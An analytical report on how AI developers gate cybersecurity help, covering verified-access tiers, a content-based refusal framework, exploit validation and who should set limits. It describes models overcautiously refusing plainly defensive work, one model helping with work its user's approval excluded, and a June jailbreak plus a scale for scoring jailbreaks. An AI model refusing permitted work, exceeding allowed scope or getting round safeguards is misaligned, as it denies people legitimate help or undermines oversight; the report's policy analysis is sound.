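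From 15 December 2026, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant authentication and no longer allows long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends that companies switch to a system in which programs prove their identity with short-lived credentials. A company whose incident response agents still use long-lived keys could lose its access on that date and might not notice until the next intrusion.

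Anthropic tested how much difference the tiers make by giving Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges in CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the following results.

| Access | Trials blocked (of 50) | Trials completed (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
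| None | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 | 34 |

The Red Team success rate of 68 percent is nearly the same as the 67.6 percent that ETV Bharat gives for the model with no safeguards. So Claude's classifiers did the blocking in this test, and the model itself seems to have refused little. In OpenAI's test of advanced requests, by contrast, removing the outside screening from GPT-5.6 Sol raised its completion rate by only half a percentage point. The two tests used different tasks, but they suggest that approval to bypass classifiers makes a bigger difference on Claude than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

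The test is less informative about Defense Access. Planning and carrying out a staged attack is mostly Red Team work, so the 46 blocks were probably intended. Block rates for malware analysis or for reading an intruder's logs would be more useful to a defender, but Anthropic does not appear to have published them.

### An administrator who analyses malware

If an administrator finds a suspicious program on a company server and asks Claude what it does, the classifiers may stop the request. They stopped a newsletter writer at AppSec Santa (2026) who asked about a worm that targeted Claude Code, and the notice linked to the application form for Anthropic's verified access program.

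The administrator's work falls under Defense Access, but the administrator may not be able to apply. Anthropic accepts one application per organization, and only from an owner of the organization's Claude account or an admin of its Claude Console account. Companies use the Console to manage programs that call the model. The applicant gives the company's legal name, address and registration number, describes the security work and confirms that the required controls are in place.

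A company's Claude and Console accounts count as separate organizations, so approval for one doesn't carry over to the other, and it's easy to apply from the wrong one. After approval, the looser limits turn on automatically for every user on a Team plan, so someone who took over a salesperson's account would have them too. On an Enterprise plan or in the Console, the limits stay the same until an admin assigns the access to a role or a workspace.

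A two-day review is quick for routine work, but the intruder at Hugging Face was active for only about four days. A company that applied after discovering such an intrusion might not get an answer until the most urgent work was over, so it should apply beforehand.

Defense Access is open to employees outside the security team if they regularly do security work. This suits administrators better than OpenAI's approach, which considers whether an applicant strengthens the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. But the administrator locked out of a server may have no other security work to describe, and recovering a lost password isn't on the list of permitted tasks, so the program may not help with that request.

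### A researcher who develops exploits

An independent researcher can apply as an individual, with a government-issued photo ID and possibly a live selfie. But individuals can get only Defense Access, and Anthropic places exploit development and penetration testing in the Red Team tier. The researcher may use Claude to check that a reported flaw is real, which presumably includes some proofs of concept. Building a complete exploit would probably still trigger a block.

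Anthropic invites bug bounty hunters to apply for Defense Access and counts their independent work as internal use, so they don't need the separate approval for client work. But many bounties involve breaking into a live website, which sounds much more like penetration testing than validating a known flaw.

A researcher who sells testing services through a registered company may instead qualify for Red Team Access. Anthropic accepts a recent CVE credit, a public acknowledgement for reporting a catalogued flaw, as evidence if it is in the firm's own name. It gives no minimum number of employees for firms with this evidence, but a firm without such a credit or an equivalent needs at least two certified testers, which excludes a person working alone. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval, and even a tiny firm would have to confirm that it does background checks and controls its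 network.

The revision may leave some established researchers with better access on older models than on newer ones. Help Net Security reports that existing members keep their settings for previous models, so someone approved for dual-use work in the spring might still be able to develop exploits with Opus 4.8 but be blocked on Opus 5.5. OpenAI's Blue users face a similar choice between a newer model and one that refuses less.

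On its help page, Anthropic doesn't give a reason for excluding individuals from the Red Team tier. A plausible one is that an organization has more to lose from misuse and can supply controls that a single person can't, such as colleagues who would notice a stolen account. That concern is reasonable, but the exclusion makes a researcher with a long public record of reporting flaws ineligible for a tier that a company might enter with a single reported flaw as its main evidence.

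### A testing firm working for clients

A penetration testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a CVE credit, an accreditation such as CREST, full membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident response teams), or authority to assign CVE numbers. A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services, and have two certified testers. It must also provide a recent client reference, test report or statement of work.

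Red Team approval alone doesn't let the firm test its clients' systems. By default, every tier covers only internal use, meaning work on the organization's own code, products and infrastructure. To do security work for customers, the firm must apply separately for each service, and it can do so only after it is approved for internal use.

A testing firm usually falls under the managed service category. Its staff use Claude and review the results, and the client receives only a finished product, such as a report. The client can't prompt the model or see its raw output. The firm describes how the service runs and names a security contact and a company officer who signs off on the application. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, so the whole process would take at least three weeks even if both reviews met their targets. A firm that qualifies for Defense Access gets that tier while it waits,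 but it could lose its place in the program if it serves a client before the external approval.

Rules for products are stricter. A company can apply to sell a defensive tool built on Claude if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for tools that let customers prompt the model.

These rules are clearer than OpenAI's for an outside firm that runs small companies' servers, because Anthropic plainly allows such a firm to apply as a managed service.

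The firm also has to stay within its limit of 75 Red Team users. In the Console, every admin counts toward that limit, even those who don't test anything. If the total rises above 75, all of the firm's workspaces lose their access until it falls again, which could interrupt a test.

Anthropic can check a firm's accreditation, but it doesn't verify each job. In-house and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. Established testing firms may also test only systems they are authorized to assess, but the evidence listed for them doesn't include this confirmation. A dishonest employee at an accredited firm could still use Claude against a company that never hired the firm.

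### Who keeps the data

Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the program so it can look for misuse. Its early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations with zero data retention. By July, these organizations could join by creating a separate workspace with retention turned on.

Organizations that already have a data retention exemption for Claude Fable or Mythos can now use every model in the program without retention, but only for internal work. That limit may be awkward for a testing firm, whose clients might not want Anthropic to store details of their unpatched flaws.

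Anthropic plans to offer eligible organizations a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let them keep the data in cloud storage they control. In October it expected to release the system that autumn, but according to its help page, the system was still not generally available at the start of December. The delay mattered most to Amazon Bedrock customers. The program normally requires human review of automated safety flags, which Bedrock doesn't support, so only organizations with an exemption could join through Bedrock.

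unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that verified US public-sector security teams have been able to use Mythos 5.2 since 1 December through Bedrock on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for US government work. The teams must pass the program's checks and meet additional eligibility requirements.

### The US government's part

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. The tier is for teams that test systems such as power grids, aircraft operating systems and transfers between banks by attacking them. An electricity company that only defends its network would normally need Defense Access, which involves no such review.

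The federal government helped decide who could use Mythos before this tier existed. Newsday reported that after the June export controls, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 only for US organizations that the government had approved. Glasswing members don't need a new approval for the models they already use.

Anthropic's help pages don't explain what the US government checks or whether it can veto an applicant. This could matter a lot to a company that tests power grids in Europe or Asia, because a foreign government would help decide whether it gets the least restricted version of Claude. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organizations eligible, including some abroad.

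Across the program, Anthropic also considers whether someone could pass on an organization's access or force the organization to share it. It is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, but does not exclude them all, since the government contractor Booz Allen took part in Glasswing. One Booz Allen analyst used Mythos Preview to review 138 code repositories in 12 days, according to unwire.hk.

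In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described this kind of selective access as a new source of power over which defenders get the best tools. The October rules address part of this criticism by specifying what evidence applicants need. Anthropic still makes the final decision and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

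### What no tier permits

Even for users with Specialized Access, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, damage in the physical world, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent.

Even this list can exclude legitimate work. An administrator may want to flood a company's own website with traffic to test its defences, and this might not be allowed at any tier, depending on how Anthropic applies the ban on denial-of-service attacks. The rule on stated intent should rarely affect defenders, but it won't stop attackers who don't reveal their plans.

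The September approval email mentioned command-and-control infrastructure, but the new list doesn't. Red Team Access covers imitating real attackers and building offensive tools, so approved teams may now be able to set up this infrastructure for a test, though Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly.

### Complaints about too little and too much checking

Helton, who had been blocked while asking Claude Code about a harmless feature of a programming tool, joined the original program in April, and Anthropic approved him within days. He then found that Claude would help with a kind of work his approval expressly excluded, and wrote that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust". He compared the program to the rules that require banks to identify customers and watch for unusual activity, and asked whether such checks would protect an AI company in court if they didn't work.

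This is one man's account of Opus 4.7 in the program's first weeks. The October revision addresses his complaint about vetting fairly well for Red Team Access, where applicants must now provide evidence that Anthropic can check independently. It changes less for Defense Access, which still depends largely on an identity check and the applicant's own description of the work. The CyScenarioBench result doesn't show whether Anthropic has fixed the other problem. Zero blocks under Red Team Access is good news for testers, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards would still stop a prohibited request from one of them.

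Other users complained that they couldn't apply at all. In a forum post titled *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security software said most of his requests to Opus 4.8 failed in Cursor, a coding tool made by another company. Anthropic's form sent him to Cursor, where he found no way to apply. Customers of such tools can now ask for an enrollment link, but only if the toolmaker supports the program.

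Red teams still face slow reviews, which Anthropic says are running past the two-week target because of high demand. Granting Defense Access in the meantime helps a team that also investigates incidents, but does little for one whose next job is a penetration test. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

Anthropic also warns that the model may still refuse work that an approved user's tier allows, and that the classifiers may still block it. It advises users to check that an admin has assigned their access, that they are in the right workspace, and that the task falls within their tier. These checks will not fix a mistake by the classifier.

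## Where the line should fall and who should draw it

OpenAI and Anthropic decide what to refuse partly by the type of work and partly by who is asking. They could also consider the reason a user gives, or what a particular answer would let someone do. These criteria often lead to different decisions about the same request.

### Four grounds for refusing

Training a model to decline anything about malware or break-ins is the simplest approach, and it would stop attackers from getting help by using a cover story. It would also block defenders, who work on the same topics, and miss some harmful requests that sound ordinary. Linder and colleagues report that three leading models refused to help scrape a website protected against bots, but agreed to search a cloud account for credentials, download them and clear the activity logs. The scraping request contained phrases such as "reverse engineer"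 and "bypass". The cloud request read like routine administration, although carrying it out could do much more damage.

Attackers can easily lie about their intent, so a claim of harmless purpose is a poor reason to help someone, although an announced plan to do harm is still a good reason to refuse. Relying on stated intent can also lead a model to give opposite answers to requests for identical work, as happened with the two cloud-account requests that differed only in their opening words.

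Verified identity is harder to fake, and it lets a developer answer the same request differently for different people. But knowing who someone is doesn't show what they are doing or whether they have permission to do it.

Technical content means what the answer would enable, whoever asked for it. A policy based on content treats a persuasive attacker and a blunt administrator the same way, and an auditor can check its decisions against written criteria. It can't distinguish an administrator from a thief when both want the same thing done to the same server, but it can limit the harm from a wrong guess.

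### The five dimensions of Irregular's framework

The framework that Linder and colleagues published in February 2026 is the most detailed proposal for judging requests by content. It weighs how much an answer would help an attacker against how much it would help defenders. Experts rate each request on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What the experts estimate | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out if it complied | None or almost none, minimal, meaningful, full or near-full |
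| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Negligible, low, medium, high, critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise a correct answer would show | Non-expert, apprentice (about 1–3 years' experience), practitioner (3–10 years), expert (over 10 years) |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's defences | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential |
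| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users make such a request | Extremely rare, quite uncommon, occasional, quite common, extremely common |

The first three dimensions estimate how valuable an answer would be to an attacker. Contribution and complexity indicate how much more likely the attack becomes. If the model does most of the work, and that work normally requires ten years of experience, a novice gains far more than from a web search. Offensive risk covers the potential damage, including how far it could spread, how quickly it would happen, whether anyone could undo it and how likely someone is to notice.

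Benefit and frequency together give an estimate of the value to defenders. Frequency matters because a small improvement can add up across many users. Complexity also adds to this value because an expert answer lets less experienced defenders do work they couldn't do alone, so a difficult request is not necessarily suspicious.

A single answer may support several attacks. A map of privileges in Active Directory, for instance, could help someone spread ransomware through a company or merely read a colleague's email. Linder and colleagues suggest either averaging over the plausible attacks or using the worst one. The choice matters to administrators because judging by the worst case would make almost any audit of privileges look dangerous.

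To develop the dimensions, security and AI safety experts wrote requests ranging from benign to malicious and rated them, ignoring any stated purpose. They then looked for pairs of requests with identical ratings that a reasonable policy might treat differently. Each pair suggested that a dimension was missing or badly defined, so the experts revised the list and tried again until they found no obvious counterexamples. Irregular describes the result as a synthesis of expert judgment, not an objective measurement.

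### Turning ratings into decisions

A developer turns the ratings into a policy with a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. The strictest of the paper's three trees has two questions. The model refuses if the offensive risk is above low or the defensive benefit is below moderate, and it complies otherwise.

The other two trees use all five dimensions, and one is more permissive than the other. Linder and colleagues don't recommend any of the three and say the strictest would certainly block many useful defensive requests.

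One of their comparisons shows how much a single rating can matter. The work in question contributes meaningfully to an attack, carries medium risk, takes an apprentice's skill and has significant defensive benefit. The model refuses it under the strictest policy and does it under the most permissive one. Under the policy in between, the model complies if legitimate users ask for the work quite commonly and refuses if they seldom do. This rule would be hard on administrators, because many of their legitimate jobs come up only once or twice a year.

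### Five administrators' requests

The table applies a strict and a permissive policy to requests from the paper. The strict policy is the tree with two questions. The permissive policy is a simplified rule that allows low-risk requests, and medium-risk requests with at least moderate defensive benefit. This rule matches the example decisions Linder and colleagues give for their most permissive tree, but the full tree might decide some other requests differently.

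| Request | Offensive risk | Defensive benefit | Strict policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove unnecessary rights from a cloud permissions policy | Negligible | At least moderate (assumed here) | Comply | Comply |
| Run a script whenever a user logs in to Windows | Low | Negligible | Refuse | Comply |
| Load software whenever a Cisco Meraki network device starts | Medium | Negligible | Refuse | Refuse |
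| Review a DNS configuration and suggest a more secure one | Medium | Significant | Refuse | Comply |
| Stop a monitoring system from sending alerts about traffic to certain addresses | Medium | Moderate | Refuse | Comply |

The Windows and Cisco requests are worded almost identically. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, puts both under the same heading, so a policy based on topic would probably treat them alike. The experts rated them differently because administrators often run scripts at login, doing so takes little skill, and antivirus software would probably detect a malicious one. Loading one's own software onto a Meraki device is less likely to be legitimate and takes expert knowledge, and such devices have weaker means of detecting an attack.

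The strict policy still blocks the Windows request because the experts rated its defensive benefit as negligible. The paper's discussion, however, describes the request as having "meaningful defensive relevance". The experts probably rated it low because running a login script is ordinary administration, which keeps computers useful without making them much safer.

The same problem affects more than login scripts. Linder and colleagues also rate the defensive benefit of converting image files between formats as negligible, so a model that followed the strict policy literally would refuse that too. A developer could avoid this by applying the policy only to requests that a filter has identified as security work, but those would presumably include a request to get into a locked server. A better policy would count keeping a business running as a benefit, alongside defence.

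The refusal of the DNS request (DNS is the system that translates website names into addresses) shows that the strict policy can block plainly defensive work. Under the permissive policy, a model might help an intruder who makes the request about alerts. An administrator might want the exception because a nightly backup keeps setting off false alarms, but an intruder might want it to copy data out unnoticed.

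Another request in the paper asks for an entire intrusion detection system that excludes a range of addresses from its alerts. The experts rated it low risk, with almost no contribution to an attack, so even the strict policy would allow it. The request about alerts looks worse than this one partly because it mentions moving data outside business hours, but an attacker could leave that detail out and include the exception in a larger job.

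### Limits of judging by content

Experts can disagree about the ratings. Some of Irregular's experts thought extracting data from NTDS.dit, the file where Active Directory keeps accounts and scrambled passwords, takes an apprentice's skill, while others thought it takes a practitioner's. Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings highly subjective because experts base them on the places where they have worked. The paper recommends measuring frequency from real data instead. The risk ratings also seem uneven. The requests about cloud permissions and DNS both ask only for suggested changes, yet one is rated negligible risk and the other medium.

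Broad categories are probably more reliable than fine ones. The experts in the test by Saebo and colleagues agreed much more often on whether something was safe or risky than on its exact grade, which favours a policy with a few wide bands over a decision tree with many small distinctions. A developer would also need an automatic classifier to do the rating, and its errors would add to the experts' disagreements.

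The frequency rating covers only legitimate users, but the decision to refuse should depend on the proportion of all senders who mean harm. A request that legitimate users rarely make may never come from attackers. Linder and colleagues suggest adding an estimate of how often attackers make the same request.

The framework rates each request alone, so it can also miss an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. Rating the pieces together wouldn't always help, because an attacker and an administrator cleaning up old accounts could both ask for a list of administrator accounts, then for the ones nobody has used recently, and then for the steps to reset a password.

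The framework also gives advice and action the same ratings. A person can read a script that a model writes before running it, whereas an agent that runs the script itself may do damage before anyone looks. Linder and colleagues suggest that some organizations might want to permit help but prohibit execution. That would suit the case of the locked server fairly well, since the successor could follow written instructions without the model ever accessing the server.

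Linder and colleagues demonstrated the framework on examples but did not train a model with it. The framework gives developers a clearer way to argue about a refusal, but it is not yet known whether a model trained with it would refuse fewer defenders.

### Whether anyone can confirm a flaw without exploiting it

Developers and security researchers disagree most sharply about exploit validation, which tests whether an attacker could use a suspected flaw. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. The Russian-language *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026) reports his view, citing a TechCrunch article from 23 July.

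The practical case for Anley's view is strong. A suspected flaw may be in code that no outsider can reach, may depend on a rare configuration, or may not allow the action the software's makers feared. A team with hundreds of findings from a code scanner has to know which are real before it can decide what to fix first.

Anthropic separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It lets Fable 5 do much of the finding, citing the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. But it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch. A model that did this quickly would leave administrators less time to install the patch.

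Anley's argument weakens this separation without removing it. Knowing about a flaw is less useful if nobody can tell whether it is real, but a crash is often enough to confirm it, without a finished attack. Caution is reasonable with a proof of concept that leaves an attacker little else to do. Refusing all of the low-risk ones, as GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did in the test by Saebo and colleagues, is harder to defend.

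Where an exploit runs also matters. In OpenAI's May 2026 example, GPT-5.5 wrote the React exploit for a verified user, along with a vulnerable server to try it on. The next request asked for a tool to test the exploit on a live website by running "uname", which only displays basic system information. GPT-5.5 declined and offered a way to check versions instead, while the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool.

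The exploit's command is harmless, but if it works, the attacker can probably run other commands too. It therefore makes sense to treat live websites more strictly than a local copy, where a test can't harm anyone else. But even an exploit written for a local copy isn't safe to give to everyone, because an anonymous user could point it at a real website.

OpenAI's later descriptions of its tiers leave some of this unclear. A November version of its help page put patch validation in Daybreak Blue, but exploit validation and developing proof-of-concept exploits in Daybreak Red. Testing a patch may require a proof of concept, so a Blue user can't tell from these descriptions whether the React request is allowed.

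Researchers also reported inconsistent treatment after verification. Antipov said the same request might get a detailed answer one day and a shortened one or a refusal on another. An employee of a smartphone component maker that had not joined a verified access program said the model stopped working as soon as it detected a security task.

Other researchers were less troubled because they use AI only for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar code. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, said his colleagues mainly use leading hosted models for reverse engineering. They prefer local models for finding flaws and writing exploits, so the details never leave the company. Looser limits on hosted models wouldn't address the concern about confidentiality.

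*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for giving defenders offensive tools. Zhuo and colleagues argue that attackers used to have too few skilled people to tailor attacks to most targets, and that AI agents remove this limit. An attacker whose agents try 10,000 companies and succeed against 0.1 percent still breaks into ten. They consider such attacks inevitable because restrictions on hosted models don't apply to anyone running an open-weight model.

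If Zhuo and colleagues are right, defenders need to find exploitable flaws before attackers' agents do. That is a good reason to give people responsible for real systems easier access to exploit validation. It doesn't follow that developers should offer it to anonymous users, who may include those attackers.

### How the default limits compare

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that anyone may ask for help with a routine code review and that penetration testing belongs in a restricted tier. They differ on the work in between. The table shows where each company places the same tasks.

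| Task | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, Fable 5 after its July return | Anthropic, other models since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code and fixing known flaws | Standard use | Fixing known flaws is benign; review that finds new flaws may be blocked | No approval needed |
| Incident response | Blue | Benign | Defense Access |
| Malware analysis | Blue | Benign | Defense Access |
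| Validating a suspected flaw | Blue for patches, Red for exploits | Automatic exploit generation blocked | Defense Access; exploit development needs Red Team Access |
| Penetration testing | Red | Blocked | Red Team Access |

Users who lack a tier aren't always blocked from the tasks listed under it. OpenAI, for example, lists general blue team work under standard use, and much incident response would fit that description. The table shows which users each company expects to serve with few interruptions, and the classifiers may not match it closely.

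For Fable 5, Anthropic describes malware reverse engineering and incident response as having little or no chance of abuse, but for its other models it lists the same kinds of work as reasons to join its verified access program. The two lists may be consistent, because the program also reduces mistaken blocks on permitted work. But an incident responder could reasonably conclude from the first list that the work needs no approval and from the second that it does.

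Anthropic's categories also overlap. The script that runs at every Windows login fits the benign category "general IT, networking, and cloud administration". It also fits the high-risk dual-use category "persistence", the term for an intruder's methods of staying on a machine. Irregular's experts could separate the Windows script from the Cisco one by asking about skill, harm and normal practice, but a list of task names gives a classifier much less information.

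Anthropic's criteria include whether other widely available models can find the same flaw, which has no equivalent in Irregular's framework. Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that those models can't find, and considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find the rest. Irregular's technical complexity rating doesn't depend on what other models can do, so it would stay the same even if every attacker gained a capable model.

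Under Anthropic's criterion, the line should move over time. The company gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A trick that made a model reveal the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same trick would not help attackers today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Developers who applied the criterion consistently would relax a limit once open-weight models could do the work equally well. AISI's tests suggest this happens within several months for many tasks.

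### What an identity check can establish

Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) gives a reason to think that a person's identity is some evidence of their intent. Any doctor could explain how to poison someone without leaving a trace, but murderous doctors are rare because the long training that teaches the skill also instils a moral code. People who get the ability from an AI model without that training often don't belong to any profession or share its norms.

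This tendency supports checking for professional experience more than checking a passport, though some skilled attackers have professional training and many honest researchers are self-taught.

An identity check can be useful without establishing intent, as long as it lowers the share of attackers enough. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people who ask for a certain exploit mean harm, and that a check turns away 90 of those attackers and 90 of the 900 honest users. Of the remaining 820 people, 10 are attackers, or about 1.2 percent, down from 10 percent.

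If harmful help is 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, as assumed earlier, the developer should refuse when more than about 5 percent of requests are harmful. It should therefore refuse everyone before the check, when the share is 10 percent, and help those who pass. If harmful help is 200 times as bad, the cutoff is about 0.5 percent, and this check is no longer enough. That is a fair reason to ask more of applicants who want to do riskier work.

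The check harms the 90 honest users who fail it, and they are unlikely to be a random sample. Anthropic requires an in-house red team to show evidence such as a security certification for its whole organization, the security section of an annual report, or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. A small company could employ an excellent tester and have none of these. Anthropic also says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

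Individuals can't apply for either company's exploit development tier, and they may not qualify for the lower tiers. Neither company accepts people on its free plan, and OpenAI's minimum age excludes teenagers learning the trade. Each requirement has a purpose, but together they favour established organizations over students, hobbyists and lone administrators at small charities.

Excluding these people doesn't necessarily stop their work. According to Antipov, Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, told interviewers that the restrictions push law-abiding professionals toward Chinese open-weight models such as GLM. The developer can't monitor someone who switches to a model on their own machine, so a check that is too demanding can reduce oversight of the people it excludes.

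### Whether developers should decide

Developers have good reasons to set the limits. They know what their newest models can do before anyone else, and they can see patterns across many accounts that a single customer would miss. The public, at least, also holds them responsible for misuse. Jeff Crume, an IBM engineer, says in the company's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* that AI developers have realized they will face pushback without safeguards and see safeguards as necessary for staying in business.

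Developers have an incentive to make models too cautious. They get the blame when a model helps with a well-known attack, but when a model refuses to help an administrator, the refusal hurts the administrator's employer and seldom makes the news. Developers could correct some of this imbalance by publishing how often they block ordinary defensive tasks, so that customers could compare developers.

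Crume calls the effort to stop misuse a losing battle, because some developers will add guardrails and others won't, but he considers it still worth fighting. His argument supports guardrails that slow attackers down, but gives less support to those that block work an attacker can easily do with another model.

### Whether operators should decide

David Bianco of Cisco Talos wants the organization that uses a model to have the final say over what the model may do. He calls this operational sovereignty. He thinks safeguards make sense for ordinary business use, but he objects to an outside company imposing them on a security team and changing them without warning, because an update to a hosted model could break a defensive process overnight.

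Operators have information that developers lack, such as which servers their company owns, who works in its security team and whether a test has approval. TechRadar published an opinion piece arguing that a developer's admission process determines only who gets access to a model, and that the customer still has to make its use safe. The author recommends letting a model observe and analyse at first, and later letting it act only if a separate system with fixed rules approves each action.

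This arrangement separates advice from action better than a refusal does. A company could let its agent explain any exploit but limit the agent's network access to a test server. The agent then could not attack a live system through that connection, even if it misunderstood its instructions.

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng compares a model to a hammer, which helps or harms mostly depending on how someone uses it. He wants more emphasis on responsible use than on making the model itself safe, though he still thinks models should refuse clearly criminal requests. The comparison works best for tasks such as reading logs and fits poorly for an agent that can attack thousands of companies by itself.

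The main weakness of operator control is that the operator may be the attacker, or may be careless with other people's systems. Developers should make it easy for customers to add restrictions to a hosted model, because doing so puts nobody else at risk. If a customer removes restrictions, however, its mistakes may harm outsiders. For offensive work, Bianco's position therefore depends on somebody having checked the operator first. The position is much stronger for forensic work like Hugging Face's.

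### Whether governments should decide

Governments can weigh harms to people who are neither customers nor shareholders of an AI company, and they have intelligence about attackers that companies may lack. The US government has already used export controls to restrict access to a model, taking Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026.

Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that dozens of security leaders had warned that the intervention might weaken American defences. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, said it set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". His concern proved partly right when Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked more ordinary coding.

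The episode also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily someone could discover it. If it adds nothing to what attackers can already do with those tools, the score is 0 regardless of the other factors.

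Anthropic says weaker models could already do everything the June jailbreak unlocked, so the jailbreak would score at or near 0 on this scale. A government using the scale might have left the model on the market. But Anthropic wrote the scale after the event and had an interest in the result, so an independent body should set and apply any such standard. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has called for a new US watchdog for AI, which could take on this work.

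Government control of hosted models also has limited reach. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets this warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands. Even if he is right, delaying attackers' access to these abilities by several months can still help defenders.

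Governments are better placed to set standards than to rule on individual requests, because an official can't judge in time whether a model should help an administrator into a locked server at midnight. A regulator could, however, find out whether a developer's safeguards routinely block such requests. Governments could require developers to report how often their safeguards wrongly block defenders, have outsiders test those figures, and give rejected applicants a way to appeal.
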